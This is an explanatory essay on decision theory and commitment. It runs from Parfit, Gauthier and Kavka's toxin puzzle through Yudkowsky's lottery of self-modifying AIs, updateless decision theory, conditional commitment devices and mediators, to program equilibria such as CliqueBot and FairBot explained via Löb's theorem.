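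Gauthier's retreat matters for the lottery because an AI that loses the draw, like the islander, made a good bet and had bad luck. It should march on Gauthier's original view, but it may run on the revised one, since it now knows that its disposition has brought it 20 when it could have had at least 50 without it. The disposition benefited the 70 civilians, but they don't have to fight. Yudkowsky's scheme therefore needs the version of the principle that Gauthier gave up.

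Parfit calls another of his examples Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats his children because he loves them. Taking the drug was rational. On Gauthier's view the burning and beating are also rational, since they come from an advantageous disposition, but Parfit finds this very hard to believe. The robber already knows about the drug, so the crazy acts are side-effects of a useful state and achieve nothing themselves.

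The drug would work just as well if the man sat quietly in a chair, but an army of AIs that are disposed to fight will not beat anybody unless they actually fight. The community therefore has a reason to want its fighters to stay, but the fighter no longer shares that reason.

Gauthier also argued that people should accept his theory of rationality because they do better if they believe it. An early version of this argument started from the standard theory that a rational act is the one expected to be best for oneself. Parfit reports an objection by the philosopher Shelly Kagan that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false, and if the standard theory is false, nobody should care what it implies about which theory to believe. Parfit adds that if a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the reward would not make the belief true.

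The objection applies to reflective consistency too. If agents who follow some decision theory would all choose to replace it, Yudkowsky takes this as a reason to reject the theory. Parfit would answer that the theory may be correct, and that the agents are in an unlucky situation where they benefit from becoming irrational.

### The toxin puzzle

Parfit's madman had a drug, but Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, asks what happens when an agent has only its own reasoning to rely on. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you *intend* to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

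You would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars, so you would drink if you had to. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, and if you expect to change your mind tomorrow, you do not intend to drink. The billionaire's terms forbid you to hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or to sign a contract that gives your wealth to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink.

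Kavka's puzzle rules out hypnosis, and an AI that edits its own code to give itself an intention is doing something similar. The puzzle therefore isolates Yudkowsky's claim that reasoning can achieve the same result without a rewrite. Kavka thought that it generally could not. He argued that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, so a person can no more intend whatever she likes than believe whatever she likes. The million-dollar prize gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it.

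The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent settles on a plan and then lets the plan govern what it does. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains that, for McClennen, the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome. He wanted a plan to be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent carries it out. This works quite well for the toxin puzzle. On Saturday afternoon a resolute agent is ill from the toxin but has the million, while an agent who isn't resolute stays healthy but doesn't get the money. So even with the vial in her hand, the resolute agent can be glad that she is resolute. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticises McClennen's response to the puzzle, along with one by Gauthier.

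Even if the response succeeds, it does not apply to the lottery. The drinker's later self shares in the winnings, but a fighter with an expected value of 20 would have been better off in a community where nobody was resolute, because that community would have surrendered and left it with 50. An agent facing certain death is in an even worse position. Resolute choice can explain why an agent gives something up in return for a benefit it has received, but the losing fighter received only a 70% chance of a benefit, which it no longer has.

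In essays collected in *Rational Deliberation*, Gauthier takes a more radical position, rejecting as dogma the idea that individual actions are rational only if they maximise. He argues that the right theory gives each person a strategy, and that these strategies together produce a better outcome for everyone than best replies would. He therefore no longer needs to show that each act benefits the person who performs it. But the outcome still has to be better for everyone at some particular time, and the lottery is better for everyone only before the draw.

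### Choosing acts and choosing policies

Causal decision theory, the standard account among philosophers who study such cases, ranks each act by what it would cause. Suppose somebody offers the 100 agents a joint rewrite that takes effect only if all of them accept. Accepting has an expected value of 76, compared with 50 for refusing, so an agent following this theory accepts. If nobody makes the offer and the draw goes ahead, the same agent deserts if it loses the draw, because deserting gives it at least 50 and fighting gives it 20.

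Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one that holds $1,000. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both, since its choice cannot change what is inside, and it usually leaves with $1,000. If it could bind itself before the prediction, it would commit to taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory is therefore not reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, and he presents his view of the lottery as part of the same position.

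Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, treats a choice as the output of a calculation that may also be running elsewhere, for instance in a copy of the agent or in a predictor's model of it. The agent picks the output that works out best when every instance of the calculation produces it. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, has the agent choose a policy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation it might encounter. The agent ranks policies by how good they looked before it observed anything, then follows the best one.

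Linked choices and the view from before the draw are separate ingredients, and the lottery needs both. Take an army that loses if even one of its 30 fighters deserts:

| What the agent assumes about the others | Judged after it loses the draw | Judged before the draw |
|---|---|---|
| They fight, whatever it does | Fight 20, desert 50 | Fight 76, desert 85 |
| They do the same as it does | Fight 20, desert 50 | Fight 76, desert 50 |

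An agent that plans to desert if drawn, while everyone else is loyal, has an expected payoff of 85. It has a 70% chance of remaining a civilian and getting 100, and a 30% chance of being drawn, wrecking the army by deserting, and getting 50. Evaluating policies before the draw is therefore not enough to make the agent fight.

Believing that the others will choose the same way is not enough either. A fighter may be certain that the other 29 will copy its decision, but if it counts only its own prospects from now on, it will prefer mass desertion, which brings surrender and a payoff of 50, to fighting, which brings 20. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that expect to make the same choice both gain by cooperating, whereas the fighters as a group do better by deserting together. A fighter will stay without a rewrite only if it believes the others will choose as it does and also still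 ranks policies as it would have before the draw.

An updateless agent meets the second condition by design. An agent using functional decision theory meets it if it chooses whole policies, as the theory's developers prefer. If it instead updates on losing the draw and then chooses the best act, it deserts. Yudkowsky's remark is therefore correct for some reflectively consistent agents, but because they are willing to ignore bad news about themselves, a willingness that Parfit would call irrational.

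### A rule for emergencies or the theory itself

Later in April 2009, another LessWrong member compared Yudkowsky's proposal with the "two-tier" theories in ethics associated with the philosophers Peter Railton and R. M. Hare. These theories hold that the right act is the one with the best results, but that people who constantly calculate results tend to get bad ones. In a classroom example, a man buys his wife flowers and explains that, as her husband, he is well placed to generate utility in her efficiently. He would do better to train himself to follow a simpler code and buy flowers because he loves her. The member saw the lottery as a second tier for rationality, in which the society arranges for soldiers to do some things that are individually irrational because the overall strategy wins the war.

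Yudkowsky replied that this was not quite what he meant. He planned to work with self-modifying AIs, so he wanted a decision theory that was reflectively consistent from the start. That ruled out causal decision theory in its usual form. An agent that gives up its life after losing the draw would be following the theory itself, not a useful rule added to it. He accepted that the human version, with its penalties for deserters, was second-tier in a way, but said that even there people can be maximising when they vote for the penalties before the lottery.

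The difference affects how the agents behave under pressure. A soldier who follows a rule to fight because it usually works out well has a reason to leave when sent on a suicide mission, where it clearly doesn't. An updateless agent already accounted for such missions when it chose its policy, so finding itself on one gives it no new reason to leave.

A causal agent also has to rewrite itself in time. If it does so on Monday, it has no reason to make the new code honour a prediction somebody made on Sunday, since nothing it does on Monday can affect that prediction. If the draw takes place before it has had a chance to rewrite itself, the agent deserts. An updateless agent doesn't need time to rewrite itself before the draw.

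Parfit and Yudkowsky agree that it can be rational to become an agent that fights, but Yudkowsky thinks the fighting itself is also rational and Parfit does not. Their disagreement hardly matters for an AI that can reliably rewrite itself, because it will fight either way. It matters a great deal for an AI that cannot rewrite itself and always does what it judges to be rational at that moment. Such an AI will fight if Yudkowsky is right and it knows he is, but will desert if it agrees with Parfit.

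### When an agent thinks that it is on its own

Yudkowsky's claim about the lottery assumes that the other agents behave in the same way. He illustrates this with an election that ends 100,000 to 99,998. Anyone who voted for the winning side could truthfully say that staying at home would not have changed the result, but he denies that all 100,000 were therefore wasting their time. People who vote for similar reasons will tend to stay at home for similar reasons.

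The better an army can withstand desertion, the more confident an agent must be that the others' choices are linked to its own before it will fight. Suppose an agent gives probability *c* to the others' choices matching its own, and otherwise expects them to fight whatever it does. Before the draw, a policy of deserting is worth 50*c* + 85(1 − *c*), which is less than the 76 from fighting if *c* is above about 26%. If the community drafts five spare fighters, fighting is worth 72 and a lone deserter always gets 100, so *c* has to be above 56%.

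At *c* = 0 the agent has no reason of this kind to stay, even if it is updateless. It ranks the policies from before the draw, compares 85 for running with 76 for staying, and plans to run. It does so because it believes its choice is independent of the others', not because its decision theory is flawed. If that belief is right, it gains by deserting.

Exact copies of one program have good reason to expect each other to make the same choice, at least when they have the same information. Agents from different designers need to know something about how the others reason. Yudkowsky's condition for two such AIs to cooperate in a true Prisoner's Dilemma is common knowledge of each other's source code, or of each other's rationality "in the appropriate sense". Human soldiers are much further from meeting this condition. Some fight for their friends, some for pay and some because they have never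 considered leaving, so a soldier who thinks about how his choice is linked to the others' may reasonably decide that few of them are thinking the same way. He may also convince himself that he is an exception, though every other soldier who knows the theory could do the same.

An updateless agent also needs to know how far back to go when it ranks policies. Suppose again that a forecast places most of the fighters in one group of 40. A member of that group joins the plan if it ranks policies by what it knew before the forecast, and prefers surrender if it ranks them by what it knew afterward. It could also go back to before it knew its own strength, or before it knew which community it would belong to, and each starting point could commit it to a different war. Gauthier has a similar difficulty, because he derives moral principles from a bargain that people would have made but never did.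 An agent that rewrites itself has a definite starting point, because it is bound by the plan it accepted given what it knew when it changed its code.

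## Why an agent would agree to bind itself

In Yudkowsky's example, all the AIs rewrite themselves before the draw, and each expects to gain. But each would gain even more if the other 99 rewrote themselves and it did not. The lottery can only pick agents whose code commits them to fight, so an agent that keeps its old code will certainly stay a civilian. It gets 100 when the others win, instead of the 76 it could expect by joining them. Its refusal only slightly lowers the plan's expected value for each of the others, to about 75.8.

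So if agents rewrite themselves unconditionally, it is not a Nash equilibrium for all 100 to do so. When more than 30 agents have rewritten themselves, any one of them would have done better to refuse, because the army would still be large enough without it. When exactly 30 have, they must all fight and get 20 each, but any one of them could have had 50 by refusing and forcing a surrender. In every equilibrium where agents make definite choices, fewer than 30 rewrite themselves and the community surrenders. The rewrite stops fighters from deserting, but agents face the same dilemma when they decide whether to rewrite themselves.

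An agent might still join if it thinks the others' choices are linked to its own, but it would have to be more than 48% confident that if it refused, all the others would too. Agents from different designers probably need another reason to join.

### All or none

One solution is a conditional commitment. Suppose each agent can sign an agreement to rewrite itself, and the new code takes effect only if all 100 sign. An agent that refuses cancels the plan and gets 50, so it prefers to sign and expect 76. Signing is also safe, because if anyone else refuses, the agent gets 50 whether or not it signs.

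If one agent refuses to sign, the other 99 can surrender and get 50 each, or they can make a new agreement without the refuser and expect about 75.8. They all prefer the new agreement. An agent that foresees this will refuse to sign the original agreement and expect 100. The unanimity clause therefore has to be binding too, which means the agents' code must stop them from joining any later agreement that leaves somebody out.

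Not every agent needs this clause. If 51 of the remaining 99 cannot go to war without the refuser, only 48 are free to fight, and a war with 48 signers is worth exactly 50 to each of them. An agent also gains nothing by being the only one to leave the clause out, since it can't fight a war alone. The clause must be in place before anyone refuses, because if one agent irrevocably rules itself out while the others are still free to bargain, they will go to war without that agent.

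However, a binding unanimity clause is fragile. If all 100 agents want to sign but each has an independent 1% chance of failing to, perhaps because of a bug or a lost message, all the signatures arrive only 37% of the time. The clause also lets any agent hold out for better terms. If one agent demands to be left out of the draw, the others lose only about 0.2 each by giving in, but every agent can make the same demand.

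### Settling for fewer signatures

The community could protect itself against accidents and holdouts by requiring fewer signatures. If *k* agents sign and the lottery picks the fighters from them, each signer fights with probability 30/*k* and has an expected payoff of 100 − 2400/*k*. This payoff is more than 50 when *k* is at least 49.

Suppose the agreement takes effect once 49 agents have signed. There is then an equilibrium in which exactly 49 sign. Each has a 61% chance of fighting and expects about 51. None of them will withdraw, because that would cancel the agreement and leave it with 50. The other 51 agents get 100 each and have no reason to join. A higher minimum produces the same pattern with fewer free riders:

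| Minimum number of signers | Signer's chance of fighting | Value to each signer | Free riders, who get 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 61.2% | 51.0 | 51 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 60.0 | 40 |
| 75 | 40.0% | 68.0 | 25 |
| 90 | 33.3% | 73.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 30.0% | 76.0 | 0 |

The community gets a total of 7,600 in every row, because 30 agents fight and 70 do not. Every row is Pareto optimal, including the one where 51 agents leave all the risk to the other 49.

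Nothing in the agreement determines who has to sign. If a coordinator asks the agents one by one and their answers are final, the first 51 refuse. The last 49 then have to sign, because each can see that the plan will fail without its signature. If the agents decide over a longer period, they have a reason to wait and see whether others commit. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies this incentive in groups that need a minimum number of participants and whose members know only their own costs.

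If the agents must all decide at once without talking, nothing determines which will sign and which will free ride, so it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which every agent signs with the same probability. With a minimum of 99, that probability is 99.1%, and the plan goes ahead 76% of the time. With a minimum of 90, the probability of signing falls to 82%, and the plan goes ahead only about 2% of the time. With a minimum of 49, it falls to 2%, and the plan practically never goes ahead. An agent benefits from signing only if its own signature is likely enough to be the one that completes the agreement. Lowering the minimum to leave a margin for accidents makes this less likely, so agents are more likely to refuse.

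### What conditional commitments can achieve

The signing rules so far depend only on the number of signatures. More elaborate conditions can achieve more, but they can also contradict each other. Suppose two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to doing whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. If one player commits to matching the other, and the other to doing the opposite of the first, no outcome is consistent with both commitments.

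*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives these examples and avoids the circularity with a small change. In its model, each player chooses a "commitment device", which picks the player's action in response to the other player's device instead of the other player's action. A newspaper could do the same for the shops by accepting only advertisements that produce a definite price against every other advertisement it might print. "We will match any posted price" passes this test if it refers to the price printed in the competitor's advertisement and not to the price the competitor ends up charging.

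Their example for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used earlier, two spouses with flexible lawyers get 3 each. If one switches to a tough lawyer, the other's flexible lawyer becomes aggressive, and both get 1. Hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, even though the spouses meet in court only once.

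Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, there is a set of devices whose equilibria cover every payoff the players could reasonably agree on. An agreement can be any lottery over the game's outcomes that gives each player at least its security level, the payoff it can still get when the other player does its worst. Game theorists call such a result a "folk theorem", after a similar result about repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it. Here the players get the same range of outcomes without repeating the game.

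The proof uses lotteries, and one of its examples resembles a two-agent version of the draw for warriors:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Player 1 gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is always better for each player, so both fight and get 2. If they toss a coin to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average, but the loser would then rather fight. In the proof, each player's device contains a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two proposals match, the devices add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick the outcome. If the proposals differ, both devices play their fallback actions. Suppose both players propose the coin toss, choose their numbers at random, and name fighting as the fallback. A player that proposes anything else then gets at most 2. Adding the numbers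 prevents either player from biasing the toss, as it did in the draw for warriors.

Players can commit to their numbers without sealed envelopes. Kalai and colleagues suggest that, to choose between two options, each player could publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else can tell whether it has two or three prime factors, but the player can prove it later by revealing them.

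In the theorem, commitments are voluntary in a limited sense. For every action in the original game, each player must have a "neutral" device that takes that action whatever the other player does, and the other player's device must be unable to tell these neutral devices apart. A player can therefore decline to commit and keep its action private, but the other player's device can still detect that it has not committed and punish it for that.

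Kalai and colleagues note that the same technique works with more players if the players punishing a deviator can coordinate. The harshest punishment the other 99 agents can impose on a refuser is to surrender, which leaves it with 50. The agents can therefore sustain any plan that supplies 30 fighters and gives no agent more than a 62.5% chance of fighting, including the equal lottery and every row of the table above. Surrender is also an equilibrium.

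The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but it does not select one. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts. Each can sign any of them, but there is no sale unless both sign the same one. They will probably manage this if they can talk, but it is hard to see how they would otherwise.

In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let players make their actions depend directly on each other's actions. If the conditions don't lead to a clear outcome, everyone gets the worst payoff in the game. With four or more players, every combination of actions is then an equilibrium, because the players can choose conditions under which any single deviation triggers that payoff. The paper therefore proposes a stricter test, which an arrangement passes only if no group of players could all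 gain by changing their strategies together. Among the 100 agents, this test rules out surrender, since they could all gain by signing the equal lottery. It does not rule out the arrangement with 51 free riders, who already get 100 and have no reason to join a change.

### The right to stay away

A unanimity clause works because it leaves anyone who refuses worse off. *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 1997) considers what happens when people can stay away. The Coase theorem holds that people who can make and enforce voluntary agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson argue that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. People first decide independently whether to take part, and then only those who take part bargain with each other.

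Suppose the 100 agents each decide whether to attend a meeting, and those who attend then do whatever is best for them as a group. They will go to war if at least 49 attend, and nothing they could agree on at the meeting would have deterred the absentees from staying away. Deciding whether to attend therefore works like the signing game with a minimum of 49, even though nobody chose that minimum. In the equilibrium where 49 agents attend, each gains only about 1 by attending. If attending also subtracts 1.1 from each attendee's payoff, that equilibrium disappears and nobody attends.

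Dixit and Olson found a similar weakness in their model of a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Its outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient equilibrium. They also outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency.

Larger groups make the problem worse. *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* (Wakayama and Yamato, 2019) begins with two people who can join a scheme that chooses the efficient amount of a public good for its members. If both join, each gets 6.68. If only one joins, the member gets 5.43 and the outsider gets 6.97. If neither joins, both get 0. In the equilibrium where both are equally likely to join, each joins with 95% probability, and this probability falls as the group grows. The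 paper compares this with a looser scheme in which members choose their own contributions. Fewer people join the looser scheme in a group of two, but more join in a large group, where it can also leave everyone better off on average. So a large group may do better with an agreement that requires less of its members.

Human groups seem to do better than the theory predicts. In Hong and Lim's (2016) laboratory experiment based on Dixit and Olson's model, participants fell short of full efficiency but lost less than the model predicted, particularly in larger groups.

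*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) anticipates two objections to Dixit and Olson's argument. The first is that public goods may be an unfair test of the Coase theorem, because their owners cannot stop anyone from using them. The second is that Dixit and Olson's model has efficient equilibria, so it isn't clear why people would fail to coordinate on one.

Ellingsen and Paltseva answer with an example in which owners can exclude outsiders. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they share the cost of the good cable, each gains 8. If one family refuses to contribute, the other buys a cable alone and later sells access to the first, and they split the gain from access equally. The buyer would gain 4 from the good cable and 5 from the poor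 one, so it buys the poor one. The family that refused pays 10 for access worth 20, so it gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by sharing the good cable. The example has no equilibrium in which both families contribute for certain.

The 100 agents might also try leaving any refuser outside the walls, with a payoff of 50. But after the war, the refuser would pay up to 50 to be let in, and the winners would gain by accepting. If they split the gain equally, the refuser pays 25 and ends up with 75, just below the 76 it could have expected by signing. If it can bargain the price below 24, it does better by refusing to sign. So the agents would need to commit to charging a high price for late entry or to refusing late entry altogether.

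The definition of "voluntary" matters here. Ellingsen and Paltseva follow Dixit and Olson in assuming that people can commit to ignoring offers for as long as they like, and that anyone who does so cannot make an offer first, though they find the second assumption debatable. In their later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, all "consistent" equilibria are efficient when there are only two players, even if they can refuse to negotiate. With more than two players, voluntary participation can make all these equilibria inefficient.

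### Taking turns to commit

A neutral mediator can sometimes help by deciding the order in which agents commit. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) studies a mediator who knows the rules of a game but not how much the players value its outcomes. Before the game starts, the mediator goes through the decisions in a fixed order and asks the player responsible for each one whether they want to commit to an action. Players can decline, but the mediator enforces any commitment they make. The players know each other's payoffs and see all earlier commitments.

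In one example, two parties in a coalition vote on two laws, and each law needs both votes. Party 2 badly wants the first law, Party 1 badly wants the second, and each slightly dislikes the law the other wants, which gives the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Party 1 effectively decides whether the first law passes, and Party 2 then decides on the second. Without commitments, both laws fail and each party gets a payoff of 1. If Party 2 commits in advance to supporting the second law if the first one passes, Party 1 supports the first law, and both get 3.

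Arieli and colleagues prove that a suitable order of questions leads two players to a Pareto optimal outcome whatever their payoffs, except in some cases with ties. The mediator asks about each decision only after asking about all the decisions that could follow it. The proof assumes that players never make threats they would not carry out if they were still free to choose.

A Pareto optimal outcome is not necessarily an improvement for both players. In another of their games, Player 2 sees Player 1's move before choosing:

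| | Player 2 then goes left | Player 2 then goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1 goes right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without commitments, Player 1 goes right and both get 2, because Player 2 would respond to left by going left. Both would prefer to get 3. If the mediator asks Player 1 to commit first, it commits to going right, and both still get 2. In the recommended order, Player 2 commits first and promises to go left whatever happens. Player 1 must then choose between 1 and 0, so it takes 1 and Player 2 gets 4. No other outcome is better for both, but Player 1 gets half of what it would have got without commitments. Player 1 was free not to commit, but it could not stop Player 2 from committing.

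Arieli and colleagues construct a four-player game for which every order fails under some payoffs, and they leave the three-player case open. But the method works for any number of players in "quitting games", where players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or let it continue.

*Commitment Design* (Xiong 2018, preliminary) gets past the four-player limit by giving every player a vote. In each round, the players take turns proposing commitments, then vote on the whole package, which takes effect only if all of them accept. If anyone rejects it, the players start another round, and if the last package is rejected, they play without commitments. Any player can veto the first round's package and receive what it would get from a negotiation with one round fewer, so adding rounds never hurts anyone. Xiong shows that extra rounds keep raising payoffs until the outcome is Pareto optimal,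 so a long enough negotiation always reaches such an outcome.

Xiong's rules would impose the binding unanimity clause on the 100 agents from outside. A veto sends all 100 into another round, and the other 99 can never make a deal without the agent that vetoed. Xiong also assumes that breaking a commitment brings a punishment that is worse for every player than any ordinary outcome.

### Paying others to cooperate

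Agents can also commit to payments that depend on what happens. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If each promises to pay the other 1 for cooperating, neither gains by defecting, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

But the economists Jackson and Wilkie had shown that such promises can also make things worse. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other. If Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight, Driver 1 gets 1 and Driver 2 gets 2. If Driver 1 goes straight and Driver 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if neither does. Suppose Driver 1 promises to pay Driver 2 20 units if Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight. Like the bet made by Schelling's house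 buyer, this promise commits Driver 1 by making the alternative too expensive. Going straight is now better for Driver 1 whatever Driver 2 does, so Driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 gets 2 without paying anything, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

Geffner and colleagues prevent this by making the players commit in small steps. In each round, players can increase their promised payments by at most a fixed amount. They can promise to pay each other or to destroy money. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the promises made so far remain in force and the players play the game.

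In one of their examples, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if they both choose A, and −2 if they choose differently. If both choose B, Player 1 gets 10 and Player 2 gets −3. Without payments, both choose A. If promises are limited to 1 unit per round, Player 1 can promise Player 2 one more unit in each of six rounds, to be paid if both choose B. Choosing B together then gives them 4 and 3, and both choose B. If either player departs from this plan, they stop making promises and both choose A. The limit makes this threat credible, because one round of promises is too small to make either player switch from A while expecting the other to choose A.

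The general result covers any number of players. If the limit is small enough, they can reach any division of the largest possible total payoff that gives each player more than a given equilibrium of the original game does. That equilibrium must be "non-degenerate", which means, among other things, that a player would lose something by switching to an action it doesn't already use.

The 100 agents nearly meet these conditions. Surrender gives each of them 50, and the largest possible total is 7,600, so they could aim for 76 each by compensating the fighters. But surrender is a degenerate equilibrium, because a lone volunteer gets the same 50 as everybody else. The result would apply if volunteering alone left an agent even slightly worse off. It also requires transferable payoffs, so the problem of compensating agents who die remains.

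Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may not choose an outcome even if they can reach it, since each would like a larger share of the gain. They suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split or shares in proportion to what each player would have had without a deal. Both rules would give each of the 100 agents 76, because they all start with 50. If some agents would get more than others from surrender, the two rules would produce different shares, and the agents would disagree about which to use.

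## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

Most of the conditional agreements described so far relied on a lawyer, a mediator or a list of signatures. Agents made of code can write the condition into their own code. In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other players' programs and then picks an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, so no player could do better by submitting a different program. Yudkowsky's AIs are in roughly this position if they can read each other's code, because an AI that rewrites itself is in effect choosing which program to submit.

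Program games give "I will if you will" an exact meaning. Like the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues, a program avoids circularity by responding to the other program's text instead of its action. Any two programs that finish running therefore produce a definite result, although it can be hard to work out what that result is.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Several people had the idea separately. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace it to papers by R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004. All three found essentially the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot:

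```
CliqueBot(other):
    if other's text = my text: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

With the payoffs used earlier, a player facing CliqueBot gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot too. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore an equilibrium, and they cooperate even though they play only once. CliqueBot is "unexploitable", meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

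CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. Most models give each program a copy, but Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this isn't essential. Programmers can instead use the technique behind "quines", programs that reproduce their own text.

Tennenholtz used the same trick to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. It says that a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce it by each choosing an action independently, perhaps at random. It must also give each player at least its security level. To reach such an outcome, all the players submit one program that contains the plan and a punishment for each player. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player. (The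 theorem restricts the programs that players may submit, so that none of them runs forever.)

The scheme works only if the programs' texts match character for character. Oesterheld told Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space is enough to break it. So is rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", even though the meaning is the same. Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but programs written separately will rarely match, whether people or language models write them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language models in this setting. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques. Each program could carry a list of approved texts, but somebody would have to decide in advance which texts to include.

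Looser text checks are easy to fool. Filan once entered a tournament for short programs. Many entries cooperated with any program containing a phrase that, on its own, meant "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament. He thought the winner contained the words other programs checked for and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Players care about what their opponent's program does, so a better program would check the other program's behavior instead of its wording. It could run the other program and copy its action, but if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither finishes.

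FairBot looks for a mathematical proof instead:

```
FairBot(other):
    search for a proof that other cooperates with FairBot
    if there is one: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

No real computer can search through every possible proof, so *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. The paper calls it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and later work calls it DupocBot.

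A player could get 4 against FairBot or DupocBot only by defecting while that program cooperates. This would require a proof that the player's program cooperates when it in fact defects, and a sound proof system doesn't prove false statements. So no player can get more than 3 against either program, and if two of these programs cooperate with each other, they form an equilibrium.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough, and so do two FairBots, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This isn't obvious, because the first must prove that the second will cooperate, which depends on the second proving that the first will, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two DupocBots would do. After a few minutes' discussion in small groups, around 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and both would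 defect.

### Why they don't wait for each other forever

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P itself.

Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, each program can find it and will cooperate, because the proof shows that the other program will too. So P is true if it has a proof. The proof system can prove this implication, because it follows directly from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

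This can look like getting something for nothing, so it helps to see how the theorem works in this case:

1. Logicians know how to build sentences that refer to themselves. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, then both programs cooperate."
2. Imagine that S has a proof. The proof system can check it, so the system can also prove the statement "S has a proof". Together with S itself, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
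3. A proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. This is exactly what S says, and steps 2 and 3 established it without assuming that S is true. They are therefore a proof of S.
5. Since S has a proof, step 2 supplies a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds it and cooperates.

Each program searches for a proof that exists because of how the two programs work, regardless of which starts first, so neither has to wait for the other to finish.

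The same argument does not prove that both FairBots defect, because a proof of mutual defection would not cause them to defect. A FairBot defects only when it fails to find a proof of cooperation.

For DupocBot, the proof also has to fit within *k* characters. Critch had earlier proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, which guarantees that the proof fits when *k* is large. If the programs search for the proof by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order, the time they need grows exponentially with its length. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could instead try the known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. They left open how to build a DupocBot that runs on an ordinary computer, and how much two versions can differ and still cooperate.

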